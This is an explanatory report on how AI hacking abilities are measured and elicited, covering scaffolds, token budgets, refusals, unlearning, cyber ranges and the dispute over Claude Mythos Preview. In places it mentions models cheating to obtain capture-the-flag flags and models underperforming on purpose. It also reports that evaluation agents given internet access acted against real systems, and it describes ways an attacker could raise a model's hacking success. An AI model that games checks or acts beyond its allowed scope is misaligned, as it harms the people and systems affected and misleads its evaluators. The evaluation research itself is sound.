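K is 1 if the model ranks every right answer above every wrong one, and about 0.5 if the scores are random. It also depends on where the scores come from. Gekhman and colleagues took some scores from what can be observed from outside the model, such as how likely it is to write the answer, or to reply "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. They took another from a probe, similar to the one Anthropic used to screen requests to Fable 5.1, that predicted from the model's internal numbers whether an answer was right. They trained their probe on questions about other people and things, so it couldn't have learned the test answers in training.

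One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and the model Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The researchers show six of the answers, two right and four wrong, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by how likely Gemma was to write them puts the right one first in three pairs. Ranking them by how readily Gemma called them true does so in five, and the probe does so in all eight.

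The probe did better than every outside score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best outside score. This is a relative difference, like a rise from 0.50 to 0.70, and doesn't mean that models hold 40% more facts than they state. The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B, which is about four times as large as those models, it was 12.5%.

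In 9% of the questions, all 1,000 of a model's answers were wrong, yet the probe ranked the right answer above every one of them. On a stricter count, which also requires the model to give the right answer a probability below 1%, the figure was 7.2%. Some of these cases may be luck, since a random ranking sometimes puts the right answer on top. But they suggest that a model can get a question wrong a thousand times in a row even when a probe of its internal state can identify the right answer, and that sampling more answers wouldn't help much. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among them.

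Whether to call this knowledge depends on the standards discussed earlier. Someone who could pick the right name from a list but never recall it knows something, though less than a person who can say it. For hacking, recognising a good exploit matters less than writing one, because running an exploit shows whether it works. A model that could recognise a good exploit but never write one couldn't break into anything. The experiment also tested small models on obscure facts, so it is not evidence of hidden hacking ability. It does show that a model can contain information it fails to produce, even over a large number of attempts.

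### Better tools, same weights

In 2024 Meta published a set of security tests called CyberSecEval 2 and concluded that language models at the time were unlikely to change cyberattack or defence much. In one group of tests, the model had to find an input that would exploit a memory flaw in a short program. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard. The model saw the whole program and had to reply at once with only the input, without writing down any reasoning. No human researcher works like that. Glazunov and Brand built a scaffold called Naptime, which let a model reason at length, explore the code, run small calculations, watch the program run and check whether its answer worked. They gave each model up to 20 separate attempts with Naptime and, for comparison, the same number in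 Meta's original format.

| Model | Original format, 1 attempt | Original format, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

GPT-4 Turbo reached a score of 1.00 within ten attempts. People often quote this as a rise from 5% to 100%, and part of the rise comes from counting the best of several tries. But more tries in the original format raised GPT-4 Turbo's score only to 0.20, all of it partial credit, while the tools alone raised it to 0.71 on a single try. The tools contained no solutions and were the sort of thing a human researcher would expect to have.

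One added sentence in the instructions could matter as much as the tools. The original instructions didn't mention that the program had a flaw to exploit, and Glazunov and Brand noticed that the smaller models did worse because of this. When they added a sentence saying there was a flaw, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

On a second group of tests, where the model had to crash a program, the best score rose from 0.24 to 0.76. The rise was partly due to a flaw in the tests, since some of the programs had an unintended easy way to crash. With that flaw removed, the best score within 20 attempts was 0.58. Glazunov and Brand didn't conclude that the models were good security researchers. Much of real research is working out where to look, which these exercises don't test.

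Something similar happened with InterCode-CTF, a popular set of capture-the-flag tasks. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that the original evaluation had a success rate of up to 40%, and that another team reached 92% after five weeks of work on elicitation. The paper attributes both figures to GPT-4o, but the original evaluation dates from 2023 and GPT-4o came out in 2024, so some of the improvement probably comes from a newer model.

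Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research suspected that any single team would miss things, so they let anyone enter AI agents in two capture-the-flag competitions, with $7,500 in prizes. In the larger one, the best agent solved 20 of 62 tasks and finished in the top 10% of more than 8,000 teams. Palisade's own agent, built on Claude Code, solved five. That agent had solved 19 of 20 tasks in the earlier competition, but its scaffold wasn't designed to interact with other machines, which about two thirds of the new tasks required. Someone who saw only the score of five out of 62 could have underestimated the model.

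These are old models, and stronger ones might need less help. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested this by running five models with each of three scaffolds on general office-assistant tasks, which involve browsing and reading files but no hacking. Contrary to Starace's advance prediction, the strongest models were not the least sensitive to the choice of scaffold. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffold, or 14 points if runs spoiled by a software fault are counted as failures rather than left out. The simplest scaffold also came with a somewhat different set of tools, so the gap isn't due only to how the scaffolds organise the work. GPT-5.5's accuracy varied by only 6 points, so the effect depends on the model.

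### How long the model may work

Many tests stop a model after a fixed number of tokens, partly to save money. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compare this to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The researchers let models continue well past the usual limits and recorded how many tokens each had used when it first succeeded, giving a curve of success against token budget.

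On 71 capture-the-flag tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens, the curves of all ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, were still rising when the budget ran out. McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as levelled off if the score was growing by less than one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens:

growth at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2.

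A curve has levelled off when the last doubling of the budget adds less than about 0.3 points, which is equivalent to less than one point per tenfold increase (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3). Newer models generally gained more from large budgets, mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore understate the capabilities of newer models more than those of older ones, and make progress look slower than it is.

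Spending limits affect scores in much the same way as token limits. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave models up to $2.10 for each attempt at Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag tasks from professional competitions, and then calculated the results if the same attempts had stopped at $0.80. Claude Opus 4.8 would have solved 55.6% instead of 74.4%, but GPT-5.5 would have lost less than three percentage points, because it solved most tasks at low cost.

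Researchers often express the effect of budgets as a time horizon, a measure introduced by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. It has nothing to do with how long the model itself takes. To calculate it for hacking, Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, used the item response theory described earlier and let the time people need stand for a task's difficulty. In its simplest form,

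P(success on a task that takes people t hours) = σ(a × ln(h/t)),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as before and a is how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the time horizon. Some testers prefer a stricter 80% horizon, which is always shorter. If a is 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

Peters later helped form Lyptus Research, a small safety research group in Australia, which repeated the study with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% time horizon of 3.1 hours when given two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours when given ten million. Lyptus found that the horizon of leading models had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, models would take about ten months to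 improve as much as this one did with the larger token budget.

Elicitation may also explain part of a disagreement from mid-2025, when Peters estimated a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models and Petrov and Volkov arrived at about an hour from their competition data. Peters gave each model a single attempt. Petrov and Volkov measured four agents that two teams had entered in the larger competition, and one of those teams had spent about 500 hours developing its scaffold. The two estimates also measured human time differently. Petrov and Volkov used the time a typical competitor took, which may be far longer than a professional would need.

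AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives time horizons at an 80% success rate and caps each task at 2.5 million tokens. AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do, but keeps it to compare models over time. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon, because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the cap, and all six on every attempt without it. METR had the same difficulty with software tasks. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR no longer gives precise horizons above 16 hours because it has too few tasks that long.

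### What an attacker could add

If results depend so much on tools and budgets, a tester needs some principle for choosing them. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, suggest choosing what an attacker could afford. They ask how much better an attacker could make a model at hacking with a fixed amount of computing and no help from outside experts or stronger models. The idea can be written as

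capability of a model for budget B = the best success rate anyone can reach with it by spending at most B.

This definition is narrower than the orthodox one, which accepts any background conditions. It is broader in another way, because the attacker may spend some of the budget on training the model further, which changes its weights.

Wei and colleagues tested five ways an attacker might improve a model's performance: let it try again, let it work for more steps, have it revise its own instructions after a failure, train it on its own successes, and have it redesign the scaffold. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weights model, on capture-the-flag tasks, with a budget of eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, which cost less than $36. The unimproved system solved 58% of the 36 test tasks on a single attempt. Having the model revise its own instructions worked best, raising this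 to above 81%. Training on only 33 successful attempts also improved results on tasks the model hadn't seen, though too much of this training made its attempts more alike, so trying several times helped less.

Whether an attacker can retry matters a great deal. An attacker with a copy of a program on their own computer can start again as often as they like. A live website may lock an account after a few wrong guesses, so the attack may have to succeed in one attempt. Under a small budget, the large gains came when the attacker could retry freely, and Wei and colleagues recommend assessing the two situations separately.

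Part of the 40% comes from comparing several attempts with one, so that figure overstates how much the model improved on any single attempt. The comparison is deliberate, because an attacker who can retry freely doesn't care how often the model fails. A more serious objection is that, with enough money, somebody could train almost any model to hack, and "capability" would then measure the attacker's wealth. Keeping the budget small and ruling out outside help avoids this, because the attacker's gains then come mostly from the model. It also makes the result an underestimate of what a real criminal group could do, as Wei and colleagues point out, since criminals can write better instructions by hand and add better tools.

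### Refusals and training meant to remove knowledge

A model can score poorly because it refuses tasks, even if it could complete them. Kassianik and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5 on Cybench, where it scored 0% because it refused all 117 attempts (three at each of the 39 tasks) before using a single tool. They treat the result as evidence about the safeguards, not about the model's ability. Harding and Sharadin's procedure discards attempts that weren't directed at the task, so it would exclude all 117.

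GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% on Cybench in the first round. After the researchers' account passed an OpenAI identity check for security work, Sol scored 87.2%. Kassianik and colleagues warn that this was not a controlled experiment. The two rounds took place on different dates, OpenAI may have changed other things, and Sol's score on a defensive test fell from 91.4% to 78.8% in the second round. A smaller model in the same family, GPT-5.6 Luna, got worse on both tests. Still, refusals probably had a lot to do with Sol's jump, since it had refused 106 of its 117 attempts in the first round.

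Sol succeeded in all 11 attempts it didn't refuse. Excluding the refusals would have put its success rate at 100%, which turned out to be too high, though the 9.4% from counting refusals as failures was much further off. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, succeeded in 77 of the 78 attempts it didn't refuse in the first round, and in 85.5% of all attempts in the second. The tasks that got past the safeguards may have been easier. Excluding refusals therefore corrects a large underestimate but can produce a smaller overestimate, and the only good remedy is to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

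A model could also underperform on purpose, in which case a low score would reflect its propensity and say little about its ability.

Unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge from a model, for instance about a dangerous subject, while leaving the rest intact. It is harder to judge than refusal because the model gives a wrong or empty answer, as it would if it had never learned the subject. Gekhman and colleagues point to two studies from 2024 suggesting that after further training a model may fail to recall a fact while its inner numbers still carry information about it. This is plausible because they found in their own experiment that even models that haven't gone through unlearning hold answers they can't produce.

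Harding and Sharadin suggest testing how easily further training brings the knowledge back. However, the 33 examples that improved Qwen's hacking show that a little training can also teach a model something new. To tell recovery from new learning, a tester would have to give the same training to a similar model that had never learned the subject. If both models reached the same level equally fast, there would be no reason to think that any knowledge had survived. If the model that had been through unlearning got there much faster, the process had probably hidden the knowledge instead of deleting it.

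This comparison requires more than a model's outputs, so people who can only use the model through a company's website can't make it. A company can run the comparison on its own model before release, and outsiders can run it on any model whose weights are open.

### When "the model can't" is a testable claim

One objection is that if testers can blame every failure on the wrong scaffold, too few tokens or a refusal, no result could show that a model can't hack. GPT-2, a model from 2019, has a time horizon of about 30 seconds according to Lyptus, but somebody could always insist that it would take over whole networks with the right prompt. That person is hard to refute under the orthodox definition, because nobody can try every set of conditions.

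Evaluators usually handle this by stating the test conditions. AISI reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task and AISI's own setup, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's collection. Anyone with the same tasks and setup could test this claim. "Sonnet 4.5 can't hack" gives no conditions, so it can't be tested this way and isn't very informative. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to also publish the whole curve of success against budget. The low end shows what people with little money could do, and the high end shows what a well-funded group could do.

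However, a result can be accurate under its stated conditions and still be useless. Knowing that a model fails within 2.5 million tokens doesn't help if attackers can use 100 million. Wei and colleagues therefore tell evaluators to increase the number of attempts and steps until the results stop improving, and to show that the results have leveled off.

Sometimes a model's score stops rising even with more tokens or better tools, which is the best reply to the charge that elicitation can explain away any failure. If good elicitation could make any model look capable, this wouldn't happen. In "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, Sonnet 4.5 could use up to 100 million tokens but levelled off at a low score, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had reached the limit of its ability. On a set of medical questions, every model they tested levelled off within the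 small budget that people normally use. Kassianik and colleagues doubled DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit on their defensive test, where it had to investigate a recorded break-in, and its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%. In the Naptime experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo got the same tools as GPT-4 Turbo but scored almost the same as it did without them.

A flat curve can also mislead. McFadyen and colleagues note that it may result from a cap on the number of steps or from how a scaffold handles long records, and it covers only the scaffold they used. GPT-3.5 Turbo might have done better with the extra sentence that helped Gemini 1.5 Flash, as Glazunov and Brand expected. Gekhman and colleagues found that their models had nearly stopped giving new answers after 1,000 samples. In one group of questions, the last 200 samples added almost nothing new, even though the probe could still identify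 correct answers that the models had never given.

A flat curve supports a claim about one way of using the model, and the claim gets stronger as more people try other ways and fail. This is an argument for Petrov and Volkov's open competitions, because when many teams with different ideas and a reason to win all fail at a task, one team's blind spot no longer explains the failure. Anyone who still thinks the ability is there should say what change would bring it out, so that others can try it. Without such a proposal, the suggestion that GPT-2 has a hidden talent for hacking deserves very little weight.

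If we measure ability relative to an attacker, whether an ability is hidden also depends on the attacker's budget and the date. If nobody can elicit an ability from the weights for a million dollars, an attacker with that budget can't use it, even if a probe finds traces of it. The date matters because somebody may publish a better scaffold next month, and a million dollars may then be enough.

Published evaluations often word negative findings to allow for abilities that the tests didn't reveal. The security testing firm Irregular writes in its *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex that the model "does not yet demonstrate the ability to execute full multi-stage cyber operations". It adds that other scaffolds and elicitation strategies may be necessary to find the upper limit. "GPT-5.2-Codex can't carry out a whole attack" would be a much stronger claim than the one the firm made.

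## What have tests of hacking found?

Practical tests of hacking range from small exercises built to be solvable, to simulated company networks, to ordinary phones and databases where nobody knows in advance whether there is a flaw. More realistic tests can support broader claims about a model, but they are harder to score, and even the most realistic ones leave out some obstacle that a real attacker would face. In nearly all practical tests, the model works through a scaffold without a human hacker steering it.

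### Capture-the-flag tasks

AISI sorts its capture-the-flag tasks into four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's first Mythos model, which the company offered only to selected organisations. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert task before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. AISI averaged this rate over five runs of up to 50 million tokens each, 20 times the cap it uses for its time horizons.

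AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later the same month. Digital Today, a South Korean news site, reported that it scored 71.4% on the hardest tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, but AISI had already published a score of 73% for Mythos Preview. The two models were about equally good at these tasks, and the scores don't show which was better. GPT-5.5 also completed a reverse-engineering task, which involved working out how a program operates without its source code, in 10 minutes and 22 seconds. AISI thought the task could take a human expert about 12 hours.

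These results support the claim that Mythos Preview, given 50 million tokens, can solve about seven in ten of AISI's expert tasks, but they don't show that it could break into a company. Each task tests a few skills in a small prepared setting, while a real attack may take dozens of steps across several machines. The model may also have got some of the flags by cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capabilities. Milner and colleagues found the same problem in other collections of tasks, where models got many of the flags without a real exploit.

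### Real programs with known flaws

Other tests use known flaws in real software. The model usually gets a description of the flaw, so the test mostly measures whether it can turn a flaw into an exploit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compiled about fifteen security benchmarks, several of which use known flaws. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes how each benchmark counts success, and the methods differ so much that a percentage means little unless the reader knows which method was used.

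CyberGym tests models on 1,507 old flaws in software. For each flaw, the model must make the program crash. A crash counts only if the repaired version of the program doesn't crash on the same input, because otherwise the model may have hit a different flaw. Anthropic reports that without this rule, leading models cause a crash at least 95% of the time. ExploitGym has a harder task, in which the model must get the program to run code of the model's choosing and prove it by reading a secret string. Another language model then judges whether it used the intended flaw. The test has 898 flaws in the Linux operating system, in V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages) and in other programs.

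ExploitGym estimated that only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow this, even with the usual protections switched off. Epoch AI therefore treats 65% as a full score, so a raw score of 52% becomes 80%.

ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in V8 with the standard protections on, and gives partial credit for completing some of the 16 steps to full control. An average score of 50% therefore doesn't show whether a model ever took full control. The model could have completed half the steps on every flaw, or all the steps on half the flaws and none on the rest.

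Scores also depend on how many tries a model gets. AISI reports how often a single attempt succeeds, while OpenAI, in one of its capture-the-flag tests, counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 tries. A model that solves a task one time in five would score 20% on it by AISI's method and have a 93% chance of full credit by OpenAI's. Mythos Preview got its perfect score on 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) with up to eight tries at each.

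Models also outgrow these tests quickly. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so that test can't measure further improvement. In another test on V8 flaws, Astra succeeded nearly 40% of the time, against about 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used roughly half as many tokens. Astra's 100% on ExploitBench therefore doesn't show that it can exploit every flaw in V8.

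### Networks with a planted route

A cyber range tests whether a model can carry out the steps of an attack in sequence. "The Last Ones", the range on which Sonnet 4.5 levelled off, has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole company network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. The model may use up to 100 million tokens. It starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test breaking in from outside.

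Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The average is the better measure of progress between models, but an intruder who completes two thirds of the steps may leave with nothing. Three in ten is already a high success rate for somebody who can keep trying, as long as nobody notices the failures. AISI points out that its ranges lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms, which would make repeated attempts difficult on a real network.

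A few weeks later AISI got a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in training, which finished in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, luck could explain the improvement. If both versions had the same chance of success, a gap of three or more successes would occur roughly one time in four. AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system, provides better evidence. The first version never completed it, and the newer one completed it in three of ten attempts.

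AISI had cautioned that the first failure didn't show Mythos Preview was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network before reaching that equipment. Anyone who took the failure as proof that it couldn't attack such equipment would have had to withdraw the claim within weeks. The episode also shows that a name like "Mythos Preview" can cover two sets of weights with different abilities. AISI says that a notable jump in ability doesn't always need a new release.

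GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. AISI concluded from its April test that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had been given access to the network. The model may be capable of more, since it was still making progress when it ran out of tokens. AISI said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they couldn't distinguish the best models.

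### A network with no planted route

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both Astra models solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

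The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its network has separate parts for general business, administrators and research, and its protections include encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators' work and automatic security software, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped to build the range. The models started without a login, on a machine that could reach the network. They had to obtain the protected password record of the research network's main administrator, which would give them control of that network's Windows computers. Nobody planted a route to this goal, and the NCSC reviewed the design without finding a complete one, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which relies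 on another outlet's summary for this.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault unrelated to the model cut short the twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Engadget's headline, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra may still fail sometimes, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in twenty.

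AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI acknowledging that a model did so the first time it used the range. Part of the surprise was how the models worked, which was unlike anything AISI had seen in its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the services they encountered, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, combined what they had learned on different machines, and built or repaired their own tools.

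This bears on whether the models know how to hack or only repeat what they have read. AISI had just built the network, and its makers didn't know the route through it, so nobody could have published a solution. The models surely drew on techniques and facts from their training, as a human expert would, but they had to work out which ones applied and recover when something failed. Ryle's coached chess player, who knew every maxim but couldn't use them, lacked this ability.

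The most serious caveat is that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services directly, so they never had to break into the outward-facing machines. AISI calls this starting position "assumed compromise", according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A sceptic could call the router an accidental planted route, since it saved the models the first stage of the attack, but they still had no login and had to do everything after that. Zero Energy is therefore evidence that the Astra models can get from a foothold to control of a hardened research network, but it did not test whether they could gain the foothold. The next version will test both starting positions, with and without a foothold.

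Several other conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- Nobody was watching. The range had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an alarm.
- AISI switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well inside the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

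AISI also switched off the models' safeguards. That is the right choice for finding out what the weights can do, but the results don't describe the public product. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, in the company's own tests with attempted jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden hacking requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

Other conditions made the task harder than it would be for an attacker. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, so the models couldn't look anything up. AISI was cautious because it had given agents internet access in an earlier evaluation, to match a real attacker's tools, and in a small number of runs they had used it to act against real systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened its controls, and resumed most of the tests around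 the start of October. A better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide might also have helped the Astra models, which is why AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling".

AISI claims that the models can "autonomously compromise a simulated, hardened enterprise network with no known attack path". This claim would go beyond the evidence without the word "simulated". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

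Haigh nevertheless thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. This is consistent with the test, because many real networks are less secure than Zero Energy. The estimate is based on what the NCSC knows about ordinary companies' security, which the test didn't measure, and it doesn't predict whether a model could compromise any particular network.

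### Real phones, browsers and databases

Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* describes FrontierCyber, a benchmark from Irregular, the firm that tested GPT-5.2-Codex. The targets are real systems with their actual defences, including phones, databases, hosted services and live networks. Irregular plants no flaws and gives no hints about where to look. The model gets a starting point and a goal that Irregular can check, such as recovering a hidden flag or forcing the system into a certain state. Some challenges use an older version of a program with a published flaw, which tests how well the model writes exploits more than how well it finds flaws.

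The tester knows roughly how hard a task is when the flaw was planted, but nobody knows this for a real phone. Irregular therefore predicts the difficulty beforehand from factors such as the programming language, how much of the code the model can see, how many people have already searched it for flaws, and how many steps an attack would need. It sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite.

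Many attempts end partway. To measure how far they got, Irregular hides markers in the target that a model could see only after getting past some defence. For example, a web browser shouldn't be able to tell which other apps are on a phone. Irregular installs an app with a unique name, and if that name turns up in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's limits. Memory can't easily explain this, because the name appears nowhere in the training text. Automatic checks confirm complete successes, while human experts and a scoring program assess the rest, so partial credit involves more judgement than a captured flag does.

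Real systems also change. A secret flaw may become public in a week, and a test of discovery then becomes a test of reading. Irregular therefore fixes a snapshot of the challenges and software versions, and compares only models that it tested on the same snapshot. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the result of work with OpenAI, makes such a comparison:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
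|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the three lower levels, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones. If the difficulty predictions were good, both models' scores should fall as the levels get harder. Either Irregular misjudged some of the targets, or what makes a target hard for people matters less to a model. AISI's failed prediction about Zero Energy suggests the same weakness in predicting difficulty. So Astra's 39% score on the Hard challenges applies to this snapshot and doesn't show that the model can do 39% of what a human expert finds hard.

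The successes are difficult to dispute because the flaws are real. GPT-6 Astra found several that nobody had reported, and Irregular is informing the software's makers. One flaw let the model take control of the latest version of a widely used database system. Another, on an up-to-date phone, let an app that had permission only to read text messages change or delete them. A third was in the part of a common browser that runs code from web pages. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines such code, so an attacker would need another flaw to take over an ordinary browser. These cases show that the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in some current, widely used software. One success would be enough to show this, because the claim covers only some software.

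The tests don't show that language models can hack every target. Astra solved none of the Elite challenges and failed most of the Medium and Hard ones, and Irregular writes that the abilities it saw didn't extend to fully hardened targets.

Irregular's more artificial tests included CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long simulated attacks. Astra's average success rate was 59%, against 27% for Sol, and it completed nine of the ten at least once. On the firm's smaller tasks, Astra had perfect scores at attacking simulated networks and exploiting flaws, but on evasion, which means avoiding detection, it scored 52%, barely above Sol's 51%. AISI didn't measure evasion, because Zero Energy had no security team to avoid. Irregular's smaller tasks did, but they are no substitute for a real team of defenders.

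Over two weeks, AISI staff also used several leading models to look for wrong settings in a working copy of AISI's own research platform, and they found and fixed several real problems. This is good evidence that the models are useful to people who know the system, but it can't show how much the models would have found on their own.

### The dispute over Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it wrote that the model "demonstrates a leap" in finding vulnerabilities and working out how to exploit them. The company did not release the model to the public. Instead, it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies access and up to $100 million in credits to secure their software. Governments relayed Anthropic's claims. For example, NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* told organisations that the model had already found thousands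 of serious vulnerabilities.

Some critics dismissed the restricted release as public relations. Others pointed to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI soon released more widely. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported AISI's finding that GPT-5.5 had reached a similar level to Mythos. GPT-5.5's launch led to no catastrophe. The startup AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. The lead developer of curl saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was any better at finding problems than the AI tools the project had used before.

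These objections don't all concern the same ability. In June, Epoch AI reviewed finding flaws and exploiting them separately and reached a different conclusion on each. For exploits, it combined the benchmarks into one index and compared the models with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5).

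Epoch AI gave two reasons why people had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equal. Some early comparisons used the earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum, so a better model could not score much higher. AISI's results on The Last Ones fit the first explanation, since GPT-5.5 and the earlier version both finished it in three of ten attempts.

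Epoch AI calls Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. It does seem better, but the plausible ranges for the two models overlap, so the size of its lead is uncertain. Which model is better can also depend on whether they are compared at equal numbers of tokens or equal spending. The security company XBOW had ten experts test Mythos Preview and called it a major advance, with token-for-token precision it hadn't seen before. But The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that XBOW also found that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

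The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 level in April and 262% more in May. Anthropic's Logan Graham said that partners in Glasswing had sometimes found twice as many in a few weeks as they normally would in a year. But those companies had also started to spend far more on searching, which would uncover more flaws even if the models had not improved. There was no good benchmark to separate the effect of better models from that of more spending, because models already scored near the maximum on the existing ones.

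The sceptics' examples also have weaknesses. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it, especially if somebody has already picked out the right piece of code, so AISLE's result doesn't show that small models could have done what Mythos Preview did. Other AI tools had reportedly already been through curl's code, which makes it a hard test but may also mean there was little left for any model to find. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, but noted that it had found no new kinds of flaw.

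Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview was better mostly because it raised fewer false alarms and judged more accurately which flaws were serious. These improvements are valuable because somebody has to check every report. Skill at writing exploits also improves a model's results at finding flaws, because the model can use an exploit to confirm that a flaw is real. A company that counts only confirmed flaws would therefore see Mythos Preview find more of them for the same amount of human work.

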